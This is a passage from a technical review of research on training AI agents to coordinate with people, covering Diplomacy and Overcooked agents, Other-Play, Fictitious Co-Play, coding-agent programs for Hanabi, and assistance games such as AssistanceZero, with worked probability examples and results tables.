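where *u*<sub>i</sub> is the player's expected score given everyone else's policies π<sub>−i</sub>, and the second term is a penalty for departing from a clone of human players, τ<sub>i</sub>. As in piKL, a high λ keeps a player close to the clone. The search draws λ at random for each player, so the agent prepares for a mixture of ordinary and stronger players. The agent itself then plays with a low λ. The results of the search train the networks that guide later searches.

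Carroll and colleagues' procedure is close to an extreme case of this, with λ at zero for the agent and practically infinite for everyone else. The researchers trained such an agent, BRBot, for comparison. They argue that it does worse because the clone blunders more than people do, so an agent trained with the clone learns to expect blunders.

The table gives each agent's average share of the points, first in games among a variety of agents and then in a tournament with people. An average player gets one seventh, or about 14%.

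| Agent | Other players in training | With other agents | With people | Rank in tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies held close to human play | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Copies, some held less closely | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Clones of people | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Copies, no human data | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games, each with six people and one agent. The ranks cover the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. The top three agents' tournament scores have standard errors of about 4 points, so the tournament alone doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot. In games among agents, the standard errors are about 1 point and Diplodocus scores clearly higher. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version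 of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

Another agent in the comparison started from a human clone and then trained by unrestricted self-play. It scored only 15% with the other agents, and its moves became less like people's during training. Starting from human data was therefore not enough to preserve human conventions. Carroll and colleagues' schedule avoids this problem by training with self-play first and the human model last.

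### Inferring intentions during play

An agent can also be trained to work out what its partner is doing and respond to that, instead of using one policy with every partner. Two recent methods do this, although neither uses recordings of people.

Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, model the person at two levels. At the higher level, the person chooses a subtask, such as a place to visit. At the lower level, she chooses the steps to get there. The model assumes that she takes the best route to her current target but sometimes moves at random. The test uses a maze with nine places that either partner can visit.

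With four possible moves and the settings used in training, the model gives the best move a probability of 92.5% and each of the others 2.5%. Suppose the agent thinks a person is equally likely to be heading for a place above her or one to her left. If she moves up, and moves always work as intended, the probability that she is heading for the upper place rises to 0.925/(0.925 + 0.025), or 97%. When she finishes a subtask, the agent simulates where she would probably go next, then gives equal weight to that result and a random choice among the remaining places.

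The agent's policy takes in the agent's and the person's positions, the completed subtasks, and the current probability of each target. Reinforcement learning with simulated people trains the policy to choose well even when the target is uncertain. The policy averaged 775.2 points, compared with 763.1 to 768.5 for three simpler ways of using the same probabilities.

Very little of this gain came from inferring intentions. When Lin and colleagues gave the agent no information about the person's target, it still scored 773.4, and when they told it the true target, it scored 776.1. Inferring the target added only 1.8 points to the score without information, less than the 2-point penalty for a single step. Without that information, the new policy still beat all three alternatives when they were told the true target, so most of its advantage came from better planning. A wrong guess also does little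 harm in this maze, because the partners can't block each other and either can do any subtask. The experiment used only simulated people, who followed the same kind of model that the agent used to interpret them.

The other method is more like the 2019 procedure, but uses groups of artificial partners instead of a single human model. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent trained with many partners tends to learn one policy that is passable with all of them. In their example game, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it to Bob with a letter from A to D. Each Alice has her own code, which Bob could work out because he learns the true number after every round. But as the number of Alices in training grew, a single Bob increasingly failed to adapt.

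In Overcooked, the researchers trained ten pairs of partners with small random bonuses for actions such as picking up plates, so that the pairs developed different habits. They measured the similarity of two pairs by dividing the pairs' total score when they swapped partners by their total score when they didn't. If each pair scores 200 on its own and both mixed pairings score 50, the similarity is 100/400, or 0.25. An algorithm then sorted the pairs into groups with high similarity, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a specialist agent for each group.

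During a game, the system chooses which specialist to use. For each group, a neural network predicts the partner's next meaningful action, such as taking an onion from a particular pile. Another network, trained on all the groups, also predicts this action. The system adds up the differences between each group's predictions and the general network's over the game so far, and uses the specialist whose group has the smallest total. It starts with a random specialist and can switch at every timestep.

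Ni and colleagues tested this method with ten new artificial partners in seven layouts. It matched or beat a single best response in six layouts when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In Counter Circuit, the only layout where they tried adding more training partners, its advantage grew as they did so. Carroll and colleagues had suggested a similar approach in 2019, which was to fit several models to different people and choose the most likely one during the game.

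The "theory of mind" here predicts only actions, not beliefs. Average scores were only a little lower when the networks predicted basic moves, such as a step to the left. The training labels record a partner's intention as its next meaningful action, which is accurate only if the partner does what it set out to do. Trained agents usually do, but people change their minds partway through a task, and Ni and colleagues have not yet tested the system with people.

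## Training with varied artificial partners instead of human data

Recording people takes time and money and can intrude on their privacy. A designer can avoid it by keeping the predefined reward and varying the partners or kitchens the agent practises with. In one study, an agent trained this way did better with real people than an agent trained with a clone of human players. Results like this are the strongest challenge to the claim that an agent must learn from human data.

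### Ruling out arbitrary conventions

Suppose two strangers each have to pull one of ten levers without talking. Nine of the levers look alike and give 1 point if both players choose the same one. The tenth gives only 0.9 points if both choose it. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the 1-point levers, and agents from separate runs pick the same one only one time in nine. The agents would do better to pull the tenth lever, because it stands out.

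Hu and colleagues use this game to explain Other-Play, the training method they introduced in 2020. A *symmetry*, written φ, is a relabelling of the states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Self-play looks for the policies with the highest *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\,J\big(\pi_1,\varphi(\pi_2)\big)$$

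so that the partner follows its policy under a random relabelling. An agent that always pulls a particular 1-point lever then has a partner who is equally likely to pull any of the nine, and earns about 0.11 on average. The tenth lever has no twin to swap with, so pulling it earns 0.9. In practice, the designer gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every training game.

The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. When one player hints "red", the other may see a hint about blue, so the pair can't develop a code in which "red" means "play your newest card". They can still develop a code that doesn't depend on the specific colour. One of the trained agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

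With one standard algorithm, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score in Hanabi from 2.5 to 15.3 points. With a version of the algorithm that also learned to predict which cards were playable, the score rose from 17.7 to 22.1. Self-play scores stayed at about 24. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The players averaged 15.8 points with the first and 9.2 with the second, counting the points from games they lost. The self-play agent had averaged 21.0 with agents from other training runs, so its cross-play score greatly overstated how well it would do with people.

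An agent trained with Other-Play can't learn which of two symmetrical conventions people use. If a kitchen is its own mirror image, reflecting it turns a clockwise route into an anticlockwise one. The agent can learn to follow its partner over several laps, but it won't learn from its training that most people walk clockwise.

The designer also has to list the symmetries beforehand, and removing arbitrary conventions may leave the agents with nothing to coordinate on. In Overcooked V2, Other-Play's average cross-play scores ranged from −11 to 62 across six layouts. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* adds a signal that encourages both agents to focus visually on the same prominent objects, and reports better coordination with unfamiliar partners.

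### Partners at different skill levels

An agent can also learn to follow its partner by practising with some partners who walk clockwise and others who walk anticlockwise. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a simple way to produce such partners, which they call Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, varying only the random starting weights. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end. This produced 96 partners, ranging from cooks who act at random to experts.

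A new agent then trained with partners drawn at random from this population. Reinforcement learning adjusted its policy π<sub>A</sub> to increase the average of *J*(π<sub>k</sub>, π<sub>A</sub>) over the partners π<sub>k</sub>. The partners no longer learned, so the agent had to adapt to them. In ordinary population-based training, by contrast, all the agents learn together and tend to become alike.

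The less skilled partners were essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game by agents trained with all 96 partners and by agents trained with only the 32 experts.

| Test partner | Trained with all skill levels | Trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The 32 experts came from separate runs and could have learned different conventions, but this variety was not enough. Varying their network designs as well raised the score with the human proxy from 4.7 to 7.0, but it did not help when the less skilled partners were already included. Less skilled partners stand in doorways and leave plates in odd places, so part of the benefit of training with them may come from practice in unusual situations. This would fit the later finding by Gessler and colleagues that unfamiliar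 situations cause most of the cross-play gap in the original Overcooked.

Strouse and colleagues also had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, by population-based training or with a clone (*p* < .001 in each case), and they preferred it to all three. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

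The clone in this comparison was trained on very little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per layout, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half for the training partner and half for the human proxy. The study therefore shows that training with a varied population can work better than training with a clone made from two or three games per layout, but a better human model might have done better. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

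Fictitious Co-Play has done much worse in harder kitchens. Its average cross-play scores in the six Overcooked V2 layouts ranged from 1 to 46.

### Partners who want something else

The partners in Fictitious Co-Play differ in skill and habits, but all those that have learned anything have learned to earn the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem this causes in a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. The tomatoes are far away, so every partner in the population learns to make onion soup. When a person starts filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent trained with these partners adds an onion and ruins the soup.

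Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives some of the practice partners a secret reward of their own:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a_1,a_2)$$

Each φ<sub>k</sub> records whether a certain event happened, such as someone picking up a tomato, and each *w*<sub>k</sub> is a random weight. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes and a negative weight on onions will cook tomato soup. Yu and colleagues trained many such partners, each alongside a player with the ordinary reward, and kept the ones whose behaviour differed most. They added an equal number of partners trained on the ordinary reward, bringing the total to 36. They then trained the final agent with these partners to earn the ordinary reward.

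For any fixed policy a person might have, there is provably some secret reward that makes that policy part of an equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a secret reward of zero meets it by making every policy equally good for the partner. Such a reward doesn't make any human habit more likely to appear in training.

The experiments are more persuasive. With a programmed partner that only puts tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 278, while agents from three earlier methods scored between 16 and 23. The methods differed much less when paired with the clones that Carroll and colleagues made. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the clones covering only a narrow range of the ways people play, so a test with clones can miss failures like those with the tomato partner.

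In a study with 60 volunteers, people preferred the new agent when they could play however they liked. When they tried to score highly, the four methods did about equally well in two simple onion kitchens, and the new agent did best in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with several recipes and three pots, it averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. When people chose onions in the tomato kitchen, it did about as well as the others, scoring 340 compared with their 325 to 344.

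The designer has to decide which events to put on the list. If the list had left out tomatoes, the random weights could not have produced a partner that favoured them. The agent's own reward also stays fixed, so the agent learns to help with tomato soup only because tomato soup earns that reward.

### One agent, many kitchens

An agent trained in a single kitchen may be useless in the next one. Jha and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents in 100 new kitchens, and the agents scored zero in every one. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains a single agent by self-play in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> layouts. A habit such as walking to the third square from the left doesn't help when the layout keeps changing, so the agent has to learn more general behaviour, such as keeping out of its partner's way, which is also useful with an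 unfamiliar partner.

In Jha and colleagues' study with people, E3T scored higher than this agent in two kitchens where E3T had trained and which this agent had never seen. They suggest that this agent may have lost points by adapting to people who played badly. People collided with it least and rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, so a designer who cares about people's experience as well as the score might prefer it to E3T.

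Training self-play agents in many kitchens doesn't make separate runs agree on a convention. Zhang and colleagues trained several agents this way and compared them when each was holding an onion in the bottom-left corner of Coordination Ring. Some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. In a simpler game, which has two places and requires both players to go to the same one, such agents coped with new places but did worse with new partners.

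In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a method that makes use of these differences, Cross-Environment Co-Play. They took six agents that had trained by self-play across many kitchens, saved each at an early, middle and late stage, and used them as practice partners for a new agent. The new agent also trained across many kitchens, and it learned to predict what would happen next. Its network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, *z*, and training maximises

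$$J-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z,a_t^{A})\big]$$

where *J* is now the average score over partners and kitchens, and the second term is a penalty for giving the actual next state a low probability. The next state depends on what the partner does, so the agent can't predict it well without anticipating the partner. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this term.

The list *z* also came to reflect the partner's skill. A simple classifier could predict from it, better than chance, whether a practice partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent holds an onion, the upper pot needs one more, and the nearer pot needs two. The agent usually puts the onion in the nearer pot if its partner is skilled, apparently because the partner will soon bring another, but with an unskilled partner it more often walks to the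 upper pot and finishes that soup itself.

Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent had the highest average score, although it had not trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. The study included neither E3T nor an agent trained with a clone. The study is good evidence for combining varied partners with varied kitchens, but it doesn't show that this is better than using human data.

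### Partners with human limits

The practice partners so far have reacted instantly. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) give their partners the limits that psychologists have measured in people. The two players must land a simulated spacecraft. One controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

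Simmons and colleagues trained 45 artificial partners, each with its own limits, and then trained a new agent to work with them. The partners receive their view of the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, and their inputs take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to reach the controls. After each new input, they must wait about 120 to 150 milliseconds before the next. They detect a change in speed only if it is at least 7 to 11%, and a change in tilt only if it is at least 4.5 to 8%, depending on the partner, with adjustments for very small values.

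To test whether the limits made the partners more human, the researchers compared 22 features of the partners' play with those of 20 people playing alone. The partners with limits were a distance of 4.1 from the people, and agents without limits were 7.4 away. Two random halves of the human group were 1.2 apart. People pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times a second, compared with 1.6 times for partners with limits and 6.1 times for agents without limits. However, the limits made some behaviour less human. People and agents without limits both left the controls alone about 45% of the time, compared with 31% for partners with limits.

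Training with more human-like partners has not yet produced a clearly better agent. With unfamiliar artificial partners, the new agent did about as well as agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play or population-based training. It was the only agent that scored higher with unfamiliar types of partner than with its own type, but Simmons and colleagues point out that its own type was the hardest partner for all the agents. When they published in October 2026, they had not yet carried out their planned study with 100 people.

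### Programs written by language models

In most of their experiments, instead of training a network, Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a written description of a game and asked them to write a program that would play it well with a stranger. Each agent could run practice games and revise its program, but it had no internet access and could not see the game's source code.

The coding agent had to write a program that would score highly with partners that other coding agents had written independently, and it had no access to those partners. Practice games gave it only self-play scores, so it had to judge which version would work best with others. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote alternative partners to test its program with. The coding agent submitted its program within two hours, and the program then played without further help from the language model. Chirra and colleagues ran each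 model six times, with differently worded instructions, and paired the resulting programs.

The table gives the average cross-play scores in Overcooked V2. The best earlier method varies from layout to layout.

| Layout | Self-play | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
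| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time Simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time Wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The results on the last two layouts are the most impressive, because the cooks have to work out during the game what a signal means. They can try one, see whether the delivery was correct, and change it if it wasn't. Earlier methods had almost completely failed at this.

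The programs also set new records in Yōkai. In the nine-card game, with a perfect record of what each player had seen, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3 in cross-play and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 7.0, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. When the players had to remember the cards themselves, the two models' programs averaged 6.5 and 6.9. The human pairs in the earlier small trial averaged 5.7. Each model's programs also worked well with the other's.

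Less capable models did much worse, with GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaging only 8 and 4 in the two test-time layouts. Revision also helped, raising the average cross-play score above that of the first submitted program in all 30 comparisons across three models and ten tasks. But GPT-6 Astra beat the best trained network in nine of the ten tasks even when it had to write its program in a single reply, without running any games. Much of the success must therefore come from the model's existing knowledge and reasoning rather than from practice.

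### Conventions from a written guide

Hanabi was harder for the programs, which scored about 19 in cross-play, compared with about 24 for neural networks trained by the best earlier methods. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is difficult to write code that tracks what each player knows over a long game. They also tested the programs with the bots trained on human games and with the convention-following bot. Some of the coding agents received the written guide to that bot's conventions, with examples.

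| Agent | Cross-play | Bots trained on human games | Convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no guide | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid, Astra's program | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
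| Hybrid, Fable's program | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Off-Belief Learning is an earlier method in which agents interpret past moves as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. When paired with the bots trained on human games, it did about as well as Fable's programs, but it did far worse with the convention-following bot. The guide raised Fable's score with that bot from 14.9 to 20.3. Fable's score with the other bots fell slightly, perhaps because the people whose games trained them did not all follow the guide.

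The guide's effect is more directly visible in three-player games. In a *finesse*, one player gives another a hint that makes sense only if the next player holds a certain card. The next player works this out and plays that card without seeing it, and then the player who received the hint plays theirs. Astra's programs completed none of the available finesses without the guide and 32% with it. The convention-following bot completed 48% when playing with copies of itself.

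The hybrid in the table is the network described earlier, which trains by self-play with an extra term that favours the program's moves. If θ stands for the network's weights, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a_{\text{code}}\mid\tau)\big]$$

The first term falls as the self-play score rises. In the second, *a*<sub>code</sub> is the move the program would make and τ is everything the player has seen and done so far. Chirra and colleagues set λ to 0.2. If the network gives the program's move a probability of 90%, the penalty is 0.02, but at 1% it is 0.92. The network can therefore depart from the program when doing so earns enough points. An advantage over behaviour cloning is that the program supplies a move in the situations the network itself reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.

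The hybrids kept nearly all of the network's skill, scoring 24.3 in self-play, and scored highest with both kinds of bot. They did better with the convention-following bot than that bot does with a copy of itself. Their advantage over the plain programs disappeared with more players. In five-player games with the convention-following bot, Astra's programs averaged 20.9 and the hybrid 20.0.

### How much of this is human data?

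Training with varied partners and in varied kitchens has produced agents that people work well with in Overcooked, where agents trained without human data struggled in 2019 to match even a simple clone of human play. Coding agents have also written programs that coordinate with unfamiliar partners in games where every earlier method did badly. The view that training on a predefined reward could not get much further was reasonable in 2019 but is now out of date. A designer whose task resembles Overcooked can reasonably start with varied artificial partners, and record people only if the agent does badly in a trial with them.

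The coding agents are a less clear case of doing without human data, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the games. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts. The two Claude models could name all six, but none of the models could draw one exactly. On two new layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed, Astra's and Fable's programs scored between 64 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play, so the models were probably not reproducing known solutions.

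General knowledge about people is harder to rule out. When asked about the Hanabi conventions, the models earned 83 to 89% of the marks. This knowledge may explain why Fable's programs scored 14.9 with the convention-following bot without seeing the guide, while no network trained from scratch scored above 5.6. Shared knowledge may also help programs written by different models coordinate with each other. It could also help them coordinate with people, who share much of it, but none of the programs' partners was a live person. Chirra and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

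The colour-shuffling argument behind Other-Play shows why agents will always need some information about people. If swapping red and blue leaves the game unchanged, an agent cannot learn from the reward that people give red hints a special meaning. It can sometimes discover a convention by watching its partner, such as which way to go round a counter. In Hanabi, however, a wrong guess may lose a life before the agent has learned anything, so it needs to know the convention in advance. A written guide can provide this without any recorded games.

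## Inferring the person's goal during the task

An agent that knows every convention in a kitchen can still be unaware of what the person wants for dinner. A predefined reward cannot provide this information, so the agent has to infer the goal from the person's actions early enough to help.

### The assistance game

In an *assistance game*, such as the Minecraft building task, the person's policy π<sub>H</sub> can depend on the goal θ, but the assistant's policy π<sub>A</sub> can depend only on the history so far. The designer specifies the possible states and actions, the effects of actions, the set of possible goals, the probability *P*<sub>0</sub> of each goal at the start, and a reward that depends on the goal. The players try to maximise

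$$J(\pi_H,\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P_0}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t^{H},a_t^{A};\theta)\Big]$$

So the designer still writes a reward in advance, but leaves a blank in it that only the person can fill.

The assistant keeps a probability *b*(θ) for each possible goal and updates it after each of the person's actions:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)\;\propto\;b_t(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_t^{H}\mid s_t,\theta)$$

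In practice, the assistant uses a human model in place of π<sub>H</sub>, both to predict what the person will do and to interpret what she has done.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) set out an early version with a finite list of goals, such as dishes to cook or computer folders to open. They treated the person's policy as part of the environment and didn't require it to be a good one. In two simple computer games, their assistants substantially reduced the work human subjects had to do.

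They also proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. However, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does well in a restricted version of the problem, where help never does harm and the person always accepts useful help. With 1,000 equally likely folders, it misses on average at most about ten more chances to help than an assistant that knows the goal.

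### Watching, asking and accepting correction

Suppose a person building a house wants either a pointed roof or a sloping one, and the assistant thinks they are equally likely. Placing a block that matches her roof earns 1 point and placing one that doesn't loses 1, so a guess is worth 0 on average. She then places her first block on the front edge. The human model gives this a probability of 0.6 if she wants the pointed roof and 0.2 if she wants the sloping one. The assistant's belief in the pointed roof rises to

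$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.2}=0.75$$

and a pointed-roof block is now worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points.

If she had placed her first block somewhere else, the agent's belief that she wanted a sloping roof would have risen to two thirds, and a sloping-roof block would have been worth a third of a point. Watching one move before acting is worth 0.4 points, averaged over both cases. The shared reward therefore already gives the agent a reason to watch her, without a separate bonus for doing so.

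The assistant can use the same calculation to decide when to ask her which roof she wants. If it asked, it would place the right block and earn 1 point. At a belief of 0.75, asking is therefore better than acting if the penalty for making her answer is less than 0.5 points. If the assistant had to commit to ten roof blocks at once, asking would be better for any penalty below 5 points.

Suppose the assistant places a pointed-roof block and the person breaks it. If people break 90% of wrong blocks and 5% of right ones, the assistant's belief that the person wants a pointed roof falls from 75% to 14%. Another pointed-roof block is now worth −0.71 points and a sloping-roof block +0.71, so the assistant does best to switch to a sloping roof. An agent with a predefined reward for pointed roofs would put the block back. So would an assistant that started out 99.9% sure, because its belief would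 fall only to 98%. In an assistance game, an agent has reason to accept correction only while it is uncertain enough to learn from it.

### When the person teaches

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues treated the person as a player who also chooses her policy. She gains when the assistant understands her better, so she can benefit from doing something inefficient but informative.

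In one example, a person makes two items and then a robot makes many more by itself. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ. The person can make two of one kind or one of each, and the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples earn 1.02 points and one of each earns 1, so someone working alone would make two staples. But a robot that assumes she is working alone would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, for 45.9 points. If she makes one of each, she earns 0.02 points less, but the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, for 50 points, which is 4.1 more than it would earn from 90 staples.

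Using the best pair of policies in such a game depends on both players agreeing on them beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is not feasible with real people. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let both players learn near-optimal policies from repeated interaction, but a designer can choose only the assistant's algorithm.

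How a robot interprets a person's actions can determine whether she is able to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a game in which two blocks already stand in a stack and the person and the robot each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks beside the stack, while a tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. Suppose the robot starts out 75% sure that the person wants the tall shape, but she wants the wide one and puts her block beside the stack. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it expects someone building the wide shape always to do this and someone building the tall shape to do it half the time. Its belief in the wide shape therefore rises from 25% to only 40%, and it puts its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own beside the stack, so she gets the tall shape whichever move she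 makes.

A robot that expects the person to signal her goal would infer it correctly. If she had wanted the tall shape, she could have removed all doubt by putting her block on top, with no extra effort. Since she put it beside the stack, she must want the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this inference works with a perfectly rational person, whatever the robot initially believed.

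The risk is that she may not be signalling. With 1 point for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one, the robot that expects signals averages 2 points with people who send them, and the robot that doesn't expect them averages 1.5. But if three quarters of people want the tall shape and choose at random where to put their first block, the robot that expects signals averages only 1.25 points, while the other still averages 1.5. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that reading actions as signals gives people more control over the outcome, even if the human model is inaccurate. Their argument is more persuasive for someone who uses the robot every day and can learn how it responds than for someone who uses it once.

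### Why standard reinforcement learning failed

In the Minecraft task, Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a human model and trained the assistant as a best response to it, so they didn't have to determine what both players should do. They first tried training with PPO, but the resulting assistant built almost nothing.

The researchers think the reward was noisy partly because even a sensible guess can be wrong. Placing a roof block with an expected value of 0.5 still loses a point one time in four. Long games of up to 1,500 steps add to the noise. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing or breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do neither.

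When the reward for the assistant's own actions, described earlier, also included a term that encouraged correct placements, the share of the house it built rose to 7.2%. Training the same network to also predict the plan didn't help, and no version with that extra task built more than 2.8% of the house. The assistant needed a way to use its predictions when choosing actions.

### How AssistanceZero works

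AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, which chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. In chess, the program knows the rules and the goal, so it can work out what each move leads to. Here the result also depends on what the person does next and on a plan that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with memory that reads the history and has four outputs:

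- a *policy*, which gives a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- a *value*, which estimates the total future reward;
- a *goal prediction*, which gives a probability for each block type in each cell of the finished house;
- a *human action prediction*, which gives a probability for each thing the person might do next.

To choose an action, the assistant runs many simulated continuations:

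1. It starts from the current history *h* and picks the action *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average result of that action in earlier simulations, *N*(*h*) is the number of simulations that have chosen an action from this history, *N*(*h*, *a*) is the number that chose *a*, and *c* is a constant. The second part favours actions that the policy recommends but the search has rarely tried.

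2. It draws an action for the person from the human action prediction and works out the new state of the world.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal prediction. Suppose an empty cell has a 70% chance of being wood in the finished house, 20% of staying empty and 10% of being stone. Placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that it hasn't tried before. The network estimates that history's value, and the search uses the estimate to update *Q* for the actions that led there.

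The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often.

The assistant trains by playing many games with the human model and adjusting the network to reduce the average over timesteps of

$$\begin{aligned}L={}&\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{search}}\,\|\,\pi)+\lambda_2(\hat V-G)^2-\lambda_3\log\hat p(\theta\mid h)\\&+\lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p(\theta\mid h)\,\|\,\hat p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big)-\lambda_5\log\hat p(a^{H}\mid h)\end{aligned}$$

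The λs are weights. The first term moves the policy towards the actions the search favoured. The second moves the value estimate *V̂* towards *G*, the reward the pair went on to earn. The λ<sub>3</sub> and λ<sub>5</sub> terms penalize the network for giving a low probability to the true plan and to the person's actual action. The λ<sub>4</sub> term keeps the goal prediction close to the one the network made when it played that game, because otherwise the network overfits to the houses it was trained on most recently.

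The true plan is available as a label during training, but the assistant never has access to it while playing. The label specifies what belongs in each of the 1,100 cells, so it is much more informative than a noisy score. In a smaller test, the assistant with all these parts built 25% of the house. It built 18% without the λ<sub>4</sub> term and nothing without memory. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the policy had already learned what it could from the search.

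### How much it helped

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two others, trained using methods based on how language models are usually trained. One learned to predict the builder's next action from 10,000 games played by a clone, with the plan removed. The other started from that predictor and learned to imitate a human expert assistant. The table shows the results with the human model as partner.

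| Assistant | House finished by the pair | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero's advantage is large, but the two agents differed in how much they had to learn from as well as in what they were trained to do. The imitator learned from nine recorded games of expert help, while AssistanceZero could practise in as many simulated games as it needed.

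Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitator and with the human expert. Each person first built the house once for practice. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

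Laidlaw and colleagues did not make a full comparison with training on human preferences. That would have required comparing single actions, and it is hard to judge whether one step left is more helpful than one step up. They point out that imitation alone often comes close to preference training in language models. But their imitator built only 3% of the house, so further training could improve it a lot. The study is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant in a complex task, but not that it works better than preference training.

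### Language models that decide when to ask

Conversation is a natural setting for assistance games because the assistant can ask about the goal. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the idea to existing language models without training them. In their system, REVOIR, a language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates what the user would say in reply to a question or an attempted answer, and compares

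$$V_{\text{ask}}=\mathbb{E}[\text{value of acting after the reply}]-\text{cost of the question and reply}$$

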